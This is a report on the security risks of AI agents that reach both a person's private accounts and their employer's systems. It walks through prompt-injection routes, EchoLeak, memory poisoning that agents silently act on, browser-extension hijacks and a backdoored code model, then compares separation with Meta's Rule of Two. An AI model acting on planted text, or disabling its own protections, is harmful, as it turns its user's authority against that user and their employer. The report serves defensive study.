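# AI agents with access to both personal and company accounts: security risks and safeguards

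## What these agents are and how they get access

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Some agents can reach a person's private mail, calendar and bank account, while others work in a company's mail, files and business software. A cross-domain agent can read or act in both a person's private accounts and their employer's systems. The private accounts belong to the person, who can mostly use them as they like, but the company systems belong to the employer, which has duties to customers and staff and may not know that the agent exists.

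### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A chatbot answers questions with text, while an agent can also take actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition from the software developer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a program that the model can call with set arguments, such as a web search, a calendar query or a command to send mail.

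An agent runs in a loop that starts with an event, such as a message from the user or a timer going off. The runtime (the conventional software around the model) collects the chat history, stored notes about the user and descriptions of the available tools, and passes them to the model with the request. The model outputs a tool call. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the number of steps reaches a limit. To put next week's weather into a spreadsheet, for example, an agent would look up the user's location in its notes, call a weather service, then write the file.

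Timers let the agent act while its user is asleep. Anything a tool retrieves, including a web page or a stranger's email, goes into the same running text as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way.

One of the four was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on machines they control. It came out in November 2025 and spread quickly in early 2026. By May, more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. OpenClaw works with local files, mail, calendars and web services, and it can extend itself by installing "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code from third parties.

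Large companies then brought out hosted versions that need no technical skill. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) announced a beta in August. Grok Bot is a team of agents that share a cloud computer and sign in to the tools their user already has. Meta followed with Muse, which can book travel, fill in forms and negotiate a bill, and keeps working after its user closes the app. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that each Dot works from a separate cloud computer with a browser, and that OpenAI's plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. Its user can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams.

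### How one agent comes to hold both kinds of access

People usually end up with an agent that spans personal and work accounts without planning to. They connect their private accounts first, find the agent useful, and add work accounts because much of their tedious work is there. Vendors encourage this. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents the same assistant for home and work, and its household examples include spotting a rise in an internet bill and starting a refund request for a television that has dropped in price. SpaceXAI's examples from its own offices include processing invoices that arrive in Gmail and updating customer records after sales calls.

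Lorica (2026), in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work*, describes friends whose households rely on such agents and who have begun to talk about using similar ones with their work accounts. He also cites workplace telemetry from the security company Jazz, in which Muse touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and 39% within six weeks. Dots reached 18% in two weeks, partly because it is built into ChatGPT, which many companies already used. These are shares of companies, not employees, so a single user may be enough for a company to be counted. Even so, the speed suggests that these agents were in use at many companies before those companies had a policy on them.

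An account connected to one agent can also become available to another. A user may think of a "finance" agent and a "work" agent as separate when both use the same set of connected accounts. Heaton (2026), in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work*, describes such a case, in which a software executive's private bank report ended up in a company Slack channel.

### Assistants from the employer and agents from home

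An employer can also supply an agent and control what it can access. In *Autopilots*, Baeke (2026) built one on Microsoft's system for "autopilots", agents that join a company's directory much as a new employee does. An autopilot has its own mailbox, its own Teams account and a human manager. Its designer lists the permissions to request, such as reading the mail that people send it, but it gets none of them until an administrator consents. OpenAI's Presence, a service for companies that want an agent for one job, such as resolving billing issues, similarly gives the agent only the knowledge and system access that the job requires. The company decides when the agent needs approval.

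A personal agent that an employee connects to work usually has none of this. The employee holds the account with the vendor and chooses what to connect, and the agent acts as the employee. According to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), such agents can reach work apps but remain outside the consoles companies use to manage their official agents.

The same product name can cover different kinds of agent. GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI released an enterprise edition of Grok Bot in September with access, network and audit controls. The same brand is also sold to individuals. OpenAI wrote on 2 December that Dots were on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, whereas Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reported the same day that companies could try them free until 13 January, when the default would change. Either way, a Dot used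 at work may belong to the employer or the employee. The important distinctions are who approved the agent's permissions and whose identity it uses. An official assistant can also become a cross-domain agent if an employee connects a private inbox to it.

### Four routes of access

The least intrusive route is an OAuth grant, in which a user gives an app permission on a consent screen to use an account through a token instead of a password. The token is a string of characters that the app presents with each request, and the service can limit it to certain uses, such as reading a calendar without changing it. Meta, for instance, lets Muse users choose whether the agent may only read their mail or may also send it. The consent screen for connecting an agent to a work account looks the same as the one for a mileage tracker, and Heaton writes that most Microsoft 365 setups let the employee click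 Allow. The grant is then listed among the account's connected apps, where the user can withdraw it. The administrator of a Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace work account can also find and withdraw the grant, but can't see what the employee has connected to personal accounts.

Tokens work only where a service offers an interface for programs, and they permit only what that interface permits. In *Fixing Auth for Personal AI Agents*, Haldar calls this a "pretty small" sandbox, since an agent with a calendar token cannot browse the web as its user. This limit makes it appealing to give an agent a browser and saved passwords. Grok Bot can sign in to sites that have no clean interface for programs, and Ortiz reports that Dots can now sign in with ChatGPT's password manager or 1Password. An "agentic browser" instead runs in a profile where the user has already signed in. *How AI agents can log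 in without seeing your passwords* gives ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Claude in Chrome as examples.

Several vendors now keep passwords away from the model so that they cannot leak into a chat log. Ben's Bites, a technology newsletter, calls this an improvement but argues that it "moves the problem rather than closing it", because the cloud browser still holds a live session, the state of being signed in, which later tasks can use. *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a round-up of early experience with OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, reports that one user found the agent's browser still signed in to LinkedIn almost an hour after the first visit. To the service, the agent's activity looks like the user's, so an employer's log will show an employee signing in, perhaps from an unfamiliar address, with no indication that software did it. The user can cut off access by changing the password and ending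 open sessions, and an administrator can do the same for a work account, but only if they know that the agent has access. In *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, written for the password-manager company 1Password, Wang (2025) lists the difficulty of revoking long-lived credentials among the main problems that agents bring.

An API key is a secret string that a service issues to give programs access. The user copies the key into the agent's settings, and anything that has the key can then use it. OpenClaw needs one to reach the language model, and users can give it others for the services they want it to work with. The person who created a key can usually find and delete it in the service's settings, and on a company service an administrator often can too, but the settings do not show where the key has been copied. Deleting it also cuts off every other program that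 relies on it. Auth0's *Get AI agents into production* warns that keys written into an agent's code can leak, tend to allow more than the agent needs, and leave no audit trail back to a specific user. Auth0 sells an alternative, but the warning follows from how keys work, because the service checks the string and does not identify who sent it.

Software on a computer that is already signed in needs no separate grant of access. An agent that runs under a person's account on a laptop can generally open what that person can open, including files, mail programs and browser sessions. OpenClaw gets much of its access this way. If an employee also reads private mail on a work laptop, the agent can reach both work and personal data without a consent screen. Its activity appears to come from the usual user on the usual device. The user can stop or remove the agent. The employer can detect it only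 on a machine the employer manages, and can otherwise do little more than end the work sessions.

An agent may use several of these routes at once, so removing it from the list of connected apps may still leave it with a saved session or a key.

### Borrowed authority

Under least privilege, an old security engineering rule for limiting damage, a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. The rule is hard to apply to a personal agent, because its task is whatever the user asks for next. The systems it connects to also do little to help limit its access. In the same round-up on ChatGPT agent, the philosopher Amanda Askell recalls looking into hiring a human assistant and noticing how few existing structures support intermediate permissions.

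An agent's broad access is riskier because much of what it reads is low-trust input, which is content that someone other than the user or employer can write, such as incoming mail, web pages and shared documents. The agent can also take high-privilege actions, which can do serious harm if misdirected, such as making a payment, disclosing information or changing access rights. In prompt injection, the model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction, so low-trust input can trigger a high-privilege action. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* lists prompt injection among the risks of signing the agent in to websites or enabling apps. Users and developers can write warnings about it into the agent's standing instructions, but Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model applies these warnings, so text that arrives later can override them.

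The underlying weakness is much older than language models. In 1988 Norman Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a commercial computer that many customers shared. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write to it, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked by a party with fewer rights into misusing its own authority.

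The trick worked because of ambient authority, which is permission that applies whenever a program names a resource and an operation to perform on it. The compiler used its own permission to open the file the customer had named, and no part of the system checked whether that permission was meant for that file. The compiler had no way to specify that the file should be opened with the customer's rights instead. Most computers still work this way, giving a program all the rights of the person who started it.

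An agent acting with its user's rights can be misused in the same way as Hardy's compiler. Suppose the agent holds a valid token for an employee's work mail. To send a document, it names the file and the recipient, and the mail service checks the token. The service cannot check whether the recipient's address came from the employee or from a line in a supplier's invoice. Someone with no rights in the company can therefore supply an address and have the agent send a document there using the employee's permission. The agent is more exposed than the compiler, because the customer could choose only where the compiler wrote, while text that an agent mistakes for an instruction can also change which action it takes.

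Ambient authority can also do harm without an attacker. An agent that picks the wrong Slack channel on its own still has permission to post there. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the security expert Hed Kovetz says he keeps such agents away from his mail and bank details because they "could be taken advantage of" or could go beyond his instructions.

Researchers and vendors propose four main safeguards. Separation means that no single agent has access to both personal and company accounts. Runtime containment uses a sandbox, a virtual machine or a network filter to limit what an agent can reach. Information flow control labels data by source and permitted readers, then uses the labels to decide which actions may involve that data. Delegation gives the agent a limited part of its user's authority under its own identity, which others can record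 and revoke.

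## How a low-trust input can lead to a high-privilege action

Placing text where someone's agent will read it can be enough for an attacker to misuse the agent, often without a stolen password or a flaw in the bank's software. The text enters when the agent opens a message, web page or document. The runtime then adds it to the model's working text, next to the user's request and the agent's standing instructions, where it influences which action the model picks. Finally, the runtime carries out that action with the user's authority.

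Outside text also influences an agent's actions when the agent works properly. An agent that books a flight has to read the airline's page, and the fares on that page should affect its choice. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by blocking that influence entirely. The page has to be able to supply facts without setting goals, which is difficult to ensure because a language model receives both as text. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) warns that once the model has accepted a changed goal, that goal can shape its planning and tool calls for the rest of the task.

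In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison relays a shorter description of the same path from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which prompt injection produces a confused deputy that then makes tool calls automatically. Willison stresses the word "automatically". Many systems ask the user to confirm each action, which can block the path at its last step, though he notes that attackers have ways around this.

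### EchoLeak

An early example of the whole path from low-trust input to high-privilege action was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their company's data. The security company Aim Security published the flaw in June 2025. An outsider could use it to obtain material that Copilot could retrieve for the targeted employee, including mail, stored documents and Teams messages.

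The outsider only had to send the employee an email, and the employee did not have to open it or click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot's search could add the email to its working text along with internal documents. The email could then influence the answer so that displaying it made the employee's app send internal data to an outside server.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no sign that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

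The high-privilege action here was a disclosure that happened while an app was displaying an answer, without Copilot needing to send an email. A list of an agent's tools can therefore understate what the agent can do.

### Counting the routes

EchoLeak stayed within company systems. A cross-domain agent has more routes, because text from either side could influence actions on both. In an invented example, Dana uses one agent for home and work. On the personal side, it reads low-trust text from her private mail, web pages and family calendar invitations. On the company side, it reads mail from customers and documents that suppliers share. The agent can also take high-privilege actions on both sides. With her private accounts, it can pay from her bank account and send mail from her private address. With her work accounts, it can approve supplier payments, send company files to outsiders, edit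 customer records and give colleagues access to folders.

Five inputs and six actions make 5 × 6 = 30 input-action pairs.

| | 2 personal actions | 4 company actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 personal inputs | 6 | 12 |
| 2 company inputs | 4 | 8 |

If Dana used a separate agent for each side, the personal agent would have 3 × 2 = 6 pairs and the work agent 2 × 4 = 8, for a total of 14. The other 16 pairs, which cross from one side to the other, would disappear.

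Twelve of those 16 run from a personal input to a company action. For example, a message to Dana's private address, which her employer cannot see and its mail filter never checks, might lead the agent to send out customer files. The other four run the opposite way. A document from a supplier Dana knows only through her job might lead to a payment from her own bank account. The agent can also mix personal and company information by mistake, for instance by quoting a private message in a reply to a customer.

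These figures count possible routes, not their likelihood. A web page that anyone can edit is a riskier input than a calendar invitation from Dana's sister, and Dana's bank may ask her to confirm a payment, which could stop a fraudulent one. The remaining 14 routes are not safe either, since EchoLeak used a route inside one company. The count is more useful for showing how exposure grows, because each new low-trust input adds six routes to the single agent, but four to a separate work agent and two to a separate personal one. The total of 14 assumes that the two agents have nothing else in common. In practice, the work and personal sides can meet in four places: the working text, the connections, long-term memory and the computer.

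### Shared working text and shared connections

During a task, the agent's working text combines information from the personal and company accounts. If Dana asks her agent to move a client call so she can get to the dentist, the agent reads both calendars. Any invitation in either calendar then becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action.

An agent's accounts can all stay connected from one task to the next, even when a task needs only one of them. This is how the bank report in Heaton's case could reach a company Slack channel. A browser that stays signed in has the same effect. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) relays a warning from the security company Zenity Labs that Anthropic's browser extension keeps its access to services such as Google Drive, Slack and internal company tools.

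A connection can also gain capabilities after its owner approves it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors, which link these assistants to outside services, from mid-May to the end of June 2026. Of these, 931 (37%) changed. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live, and 21 read-only connectors gained tools that could create, edit or delete content. The Dropbox connector went from 8 tools, none labeled "destructive", to 24, four of which had that label. According to PromptArmor, such changes rarely come with a notice or a new request for consent.

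One new high-privilege action on the company side would add five routes to Dana's single agent and two to a separate work agent. However, PromptArmor sells a service that monitors these changes, and it didn't test any attacks. Many of the changes may be ordinary product improvements, and a new tool gives attackers a route only if some input can get an agent to use it. The better-supported conclusion is that an employer's review of a connector can be out of date within weeks.

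In July, The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) covered PromptArmor's count and three other pieces of research. The article adds that roughly two in five Claude connectors call other AI services. For example, a search of Zoom meetings can pass a query containing sensitive data to any of ten outside AI providers. Dana may approve a connection to one company and end up sending data to several.

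### Long-term memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as the user's preferences, contacts and unfinished tasks, and the model treats these notes as trusted in later tasks. If text from an email in one account gets into the notes, it can affect a later task in the other account, even if the user has deleted the email.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, tested whether a single email could plant a false memory that an agent would later act on. They ran OpenClaw and other agents in isolated containers with a working mail server, invented users, and inboxes that mixed ordinary messages with one from the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, gave no sign of it in its reply, and acted on it in a new session. When OpenClaw ran on GPT-5.4 and checked mail in the background, the attack succeeded in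 87.5% of 56 cases.

In another test, the user asked the agent to list what it had checked and done. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in about two-thirds of cases, but its reply nearly always revealed the attempt. Users can therefore often discover an attempt by asking for such a list, but no one is there to ask when an agent checks mail at night.

The experiment began with the email already in the inbox, so it could not measure how many such messages a spam filter would stop. It also did not follow the false memories over weeks of use. The Next Web describes a test, possibly another version of the same work, in which researchers connected a real inbox through Google sign-in. The messages passed normal spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the planted instructions without warning the user.

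*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studied an office assistant that handled email and calendar invitations. The researchers gave five agent designs the memories of a simulated working week, then ran 16 attack scenarios with four language models. The agents saved about 98% of the planted content, and it changed their later behaviour in about 60% of cases. The design that treated memories as past examples rather than established facts was the least likely to act on them.

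A planted memory can be a false fact rather than a command. Torres and colleagues give the example of a false change to a colleague's email address, which leads the agent to send confidential mail meant for that colleague to an attacker. Dana's agent might pick up such a false address from her private inbox and use it at work the following week. A filter trained to detect prompt injection caught none of the planted messages in the study.

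Torres and colleagues propose two checks, one before the agent saves a memory and another when it retrieves one. The strictest versions cut the average attack success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with the fourth, while making the agents slightly less useful. But the study did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. It also used small or inexpensive models and a simulated week, so its rates may not apply to commercial products. Zhang and colleagues recommend that agents record where each memory came from, ask the user before saving anything sensitive, and keep a log of changes.

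Microsoft (2026) observed companies hiding requests in links so that an assistant opened through the link would remember the company and recommend it later. The results varied between assistants and changed as vendors added protections. The companies were marketing themselves, but an attacker could use the same kind of route to plant text in an assistant's memory for theft.

### A shared computer

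Other software on the same laptop or in the same browser can sometimes start an agent's tasks. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported such a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The security company Manifold Security had found that another extension with access to Claude's website could imitate a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. If the browser is signed in to a work account, a shopping extension with that access could start a task that reads the user's work email.

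The attack works only if the user has already installed a malicious extension with the right access. The extension can choose only from the nine tasks, because Anthropic restricted outside requests in May after an earlier flaw. By default, the user must also approve the task. If the "Act without asking" setting is on, the task runs without a prompt, and Manifold raises its severity rating for the attack from high to critical.

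Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May and proposed that the extension reject clicks that no person had made. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News examined the version released on 7 July, found the flaw still there, and reported on 14 July that no patch was available. Until a patch arrived, users could turn off "Act without asking" and remove extensions that did not need access to Claude's site.

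The problem goes beyond Anthropic. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported in *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* that researchers had used a single extension to take over AI features in five browser products. Some of their demonstrations could access files, sensors and browser data.

OpenClaw has access to even more of the computer. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) reviewed its code and design as they stood in February and found that its main session runs outside a sandbox by default. The agent can also change its own settings and code, so text that it mistakes for an instruction could in theory lead it to switch off its own protections. Eykholt and colleagues drew this conclusion from their review and did not carry out the attack.

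Someone can also tamper with the model before the agent reads anything. The Next Web reports that Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep altered a freely downloadable model in about an hour for less than £75. Ten tainted training examples were enough to make it write code with a hidden security hole, even for requests it had not seen in training. The experiment involved code rather than mail or bank accounts, and it did not show that anyone distributes such models. But the Dana count does not account for this risk, because two separate agents would both have the fault if they ran on the same altered model.

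### Penetration tests of two company systems

Commercial developers usually have stricter coding standards and security reviews than open-source projects, so one might expect their agents to be more secure. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested this in 2025 with two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) on unnamed products, and published the results in 2026.

One product was an assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes to the code. Anyone who could view a project and open a report could supply it with text, and a developer then tagged the report to start the assistant. The testers found that an outsider with only this access could influence the proposed fixes and run commands of their choice on the company computer that hosted the assistant. From that computer, the testers reached cloud storage that held copies of other projects.

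Several safeguards failed. The development team treated the developer's tag as consent to anything the assistant did next, but the testers could hide instructions in text that the assistant read and the developer couldn't see on the page. The team also allowed only certain commands, but some of those could run others that the team had meant to block. The company's monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

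The other product was a platform where customers built their own agents. The testers posed as a legitimate customer, so the test did not involve low-trust input from an outsider. They could run unrestricted code on the vendor's infrastructure, where they found security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

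Two tests cannot show how common such weaknesses are or whether these vendors' current products still have them. The testers also had the bug assistant's source code, which sped up their work, though they argue that a determined attacker could have managed without it. Neither product was connected to anyone's private accounts. One finding also applies to Dana's agent: once the testers controlled the assistant, how far the damage spread depended on what the host computer could reach. Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox with few rights and little network access, limiting each tool to the data its task needs, checking what goes in and out, and logging what the agent does.

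### Permissions that are dangerous together

Dana could justify each of her agent's permissions separately. It reads her mail to remind her of appointments, opens company files to prepare for meetings, and sends messages to save her time. Together, these permissions form what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the agent can see private data, read text that strangers can write, and pass information to outsiders. An agent with all three abilities can leak data after reading a single malicious message. The Next Web points out that connectors provide all three by default.

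*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege misses such dangers because it is applied to permissions one at a time. The paper proposes "least autonomy", which also covers what an agent can bring about through others.

An agent may be unable to open sensitive data but able to approve someone else's access to it, which Parisel calls gatekeeping. Suppose Dana's agent cannot read the salary folder but can give colleagues access to it. A review that lists only what the agent can read would find no problem, yet a misleading email might cause the agent to give the wrong person access.

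The second property, composition, means that an agent's reach depends partly on which other agents it can influence. In Parisel's model, one agent may influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. He then counts the second agent's actions as part of the first agent's reach. Reach can extend through a series of agents in this way.

To measure how widely an agent's authority is spread, Parisel arranges a company's resources in a tree, with divisions at the top and individual files or systems at the bottom. The "blast radius" of two actions on different resources is

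d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, counting the top of the tree as 0. F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the data. Without F, two resources that meet only at the top of the tree score 1/2, and two that meet one level down score 1/8. The company then sets the largest radius that any one agent may cover.

Parisel's tree contains only company resources, but it is easy to extend to Dana's case by making "personal" and "company" the two branches directly below the top. Any two actions on opposite sides then have a radius of at least 0.5, while two actions on the same side have a radius of at most 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. A limit of 0.4 would rule out Dana's single agent but allow a separate agent for each side.

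Now suppose that Dana's personal agent can add to a notes file that her work agent reads. The shared file restores a route from her private inbox to her employer's systems, even though each agent has only modest permissions. Unless the company has set a very high threshold for which links count as influence, the personal agent's reach again includes all four company actions, and the arrangement breaks the 0.4 limit.

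Parisel's conditions include a limit on each agent's reach. The company must also have approved every link through which one agent can influence another, and no such link may combine with an approval power or join areas that company policy keeps apart.

The theory has had little practical testing so far. Parisel illustrates it with one invented company and reports no results from a real one. The model assumes the worst case for every link, ignores timing and conditional approvals, and gives reading a file and deleting it the same position in the tree. A warning from the model is a reason to review an arrangement, but it is not evidence that data has leaked. The model also needs an accurate list of agents, resources and permissions, and an employer cannot list a personal agent it does not know about or private accounts it cannot see.

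## The case for keeping personal and company access apart

An agent cannot misuse access it does not have. If Dana's personal agent has no token, password, session or key for her employer's systems, the company's mail service would reject its requests even after a malicious message in her private inbox had taken over the agent completely. Likewise, a work agent without access to Dana's bank cannot pay from her account, even if a supplier's document leads it to try.

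Separating personal and company access gives protection that does not depend on how the model behaves. A filter that catches most attacks may miss the next one, and it may do worse against a more skilled attacker, whereas separation works equally well against attacks no one has thought of yet. It also prevents some honest mistakes. In Heaton's case, an agent that never had the bank report could not have posted it to Slack. For Dana, separation cuts the possible routes from 30 to 14 by removing every route that crosses between her personal and company accounts.

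Separation also gives each agent a single owner. The employer can log everything its agent does without collecting Dana's private mail, and can shut the agent down when she leaves. After an attack, each owner knows which passwords and tokens to replace. If one agent had access to both accounts, a full log would include private messages the employer shouldn't read, while a log without them might omit the text that caused the attack.

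The argument holds only if the two agents also have separate memories, connections and computers. It also covers only routes that run through an agent. Dana might still use the same password for her personal and company accounts, or forward a malicious document to her work address herself.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Separation divides access by who owns it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published that October as a guide for developers, divides it by what the agent can do. Meta lists three properties:

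- the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a booking or a bank balance. Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent should not act unless a person approves its actions or the developer has another reliable way to check them.

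The reasoning is that the most damaging attacks need all three properties: malicious text has to get in, the agent has to reach something valuable, and it then has to do something that benefits the attacker. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives spam containing instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it. A developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches the model, or keep private data away from the assistant, so there is nothing to steal. The developer could also let the assistant read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

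Meta took the name from a rule in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's developers avoid writing code that combines untrustworthy input, a language prone to memory errors and high privileges. In both cases, the protection comes from the program's design and doesn't depend on an estimate of how often an attack will succeed.

An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, it browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages remain in the agent's context. If the agent could communicate again after reading private data, an instruction from one of those pages could make it leak that data.

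Starting a new session clears the working text, but it may not clear the agent's long-term memory. The false memories in the tests by Zhang and colleagues took effect through that long-term memory. A developer who relies on new sessions to satisfy the rule therefore also has to check or clear what the agent keeps between sessions.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent the agent's own mistakes, excessive permissions, spam, or less serious results of prompt injection, such as a false statement in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. Meta also expects the rule to suit some popular uses poorly, such as background work, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. Meta's agent Muse, released the following year, does background work.

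It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has a property. Meta treats close friends, for example, as trustworthy senders, but an attacker can take over a friend's account, and friends forward messages that strangers wrote.

### How the rule differs from the lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), published in June, describes the risk of combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's rule builds on this idea, which concerns theft of information, but also covers harmful changes.

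Suppose Dana's work agent can read supplier invoices and approve payments but cannot send information out. It lacks one part of the trifecta, yet a false invoice could still lead it to approve a fraudulent payment. Under Meta's rule, this agent has all three properties, because the payment system is sensitive and a payment changes state.

Meta allows an agent with all three properties to work under supervision, whereas Willison tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. His post lists 17 attacks of this kind on products from companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route data could leave by. But when a user connects tools from several companies, no single vendor can fix the combination. Willison also distrusts products that promise to catch "95% of attacks", because he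 considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

An email connection alone can create the trifecta if the agent can read and send mail. Removing the ability to send may not be enough, because Willison points out that a tool can also pass data to an outsider by loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. EchoLeak worked in a similar way.

### Applying the rule to Dana

Dana's single agent has all three properties and would need supervision. Splitting it in two does not change that.

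| | Low-trust input | Private data or sensitive systems | Changes or outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal agent | Private mail, web pages, family invitations | Bank account, private mail | Payments, mail from her private address |
| Work agent | Customer mail, supplier documents | Company files, customer records | Supplier payments, files sent out, record edits, folder access |

Each of the two agents still fails the Rule of Two. A malicious web page could lead the personal agent to make a payment, and a customer's email could lead the work agent to send out company files. These are among the 14 routes that separation leaves open.

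An agent can also satisfy Meta's rule while breaking separation. Suppose it can read both of Dana's calendars and answer her questions, but cannot edit anything or contact anyone else. It reads low-trust invitations and private data but lacks the rule's third property. Company and personal information still end up together in the same working text, and perhaps in the same memory, where a later change to the agent's permissions could expose both.

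Dana could combine the two approaches. Her personal agent could compare holiday prices in a session with no access to her accounts, then prepare a payment for her to confirm. Her work agent could read customer mail and draft replies, while a person approves any payment and any file sent outside the company. A different work agent could make routine changes to customer records on its own if it read only material written by trusted staff. These limits would address the attack routes within each side, and separation would stop a failure on one side from spreading to the other.

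### Restrictions on OpenClaw at work

Some employers began to separate OpenClaw from company systems soon after it became popular. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes a February 2026 Wired report about Jason Grad, a technology startup head who told his 20 employees in January to keep the agent "off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts". They could still use it at home. A Meta executive told Wired that he had warned his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. His order applied only to his team, although others have described it as a ban by Meta.

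On 10 March, China's national cyber emergency centre issued an alert about OpenClaw's weak default settings, warning that an attacker could take control of the agent if it had too many privileges (TechNode, *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Chinese government cracks down on in-office OpenClaw use over potential security risks*, officials also worried about accidents, such as the agent misunderstanding a request and deleting important emails.

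Bloomberg reported that week that China's central government had warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes a warning, despite the word "bans" in its headline. At the same time, a district of Shenzhen was proposing subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications, so the authorities were not trying to stop its use altogether.

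In joint guidelines published on 22 March, the emergency centre and an industry association advised individuals to install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, and to avoid their everyday work computers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). They also advised against storing or processing sensitive personal data in it. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences gave its users similar advice in a notice, *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, telling them not to give OpenClaw their university login, bank card details, or passwords for mail and social media.

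Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (19 February 2026) explains that OpenClaw can install code and read text from strangers, and that it acts on both with whatever credentials its user has provided. Microsoft therefore considers it unsuitable for an ordinary personal or work computer. It says the safest course is to avoid running the agent with a person's main work or personal accounts, or on a device that holds sensitive data.

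Microsoft advises companies that still want to test OpenClaw to use a separate computer or virtual machine that no one needs for daily work. The agent should have accounts, tokens and data created only for it. Staff should regularly check its saved instructions for unexpected changes and expect to erase and rebuild the whole installation from time to time.

Microsoft describes a plausible attack that shows why separate accounts matter. A malicious skill obtains the agent's tokens and uses them through other services' normal interfaces, where its activity looks like legitimate automation. It then changes the agent's settings or scheduled tasks to keep its access. The attacker gains little if the tokens belong to accounts created for the test, but if they belong to Dana's own accounts, the attacker can reach her mail and everything else those tokens open. Microsoft sells many of the monitoring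 tools it recommends, but a company can follow the basic advice with a spare computer and some new accounts.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) comes closer to arguing for separation. Its *Case Study* (14 May 2026) recommends several agents with narrow roles over a single "all-powerful" one, so that an attack on one does less damage. It also warns that OpenClaw may accept instructions from anyone in a shared Slack channel. If Dana connected her personal OpenClaw to a company channel, her colleagues might be able to instruct an agent that can read her private mail.

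Official warnings cover AI agents in general, not only OpenClaw. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* summarises advice from cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend using agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and giving no agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems.

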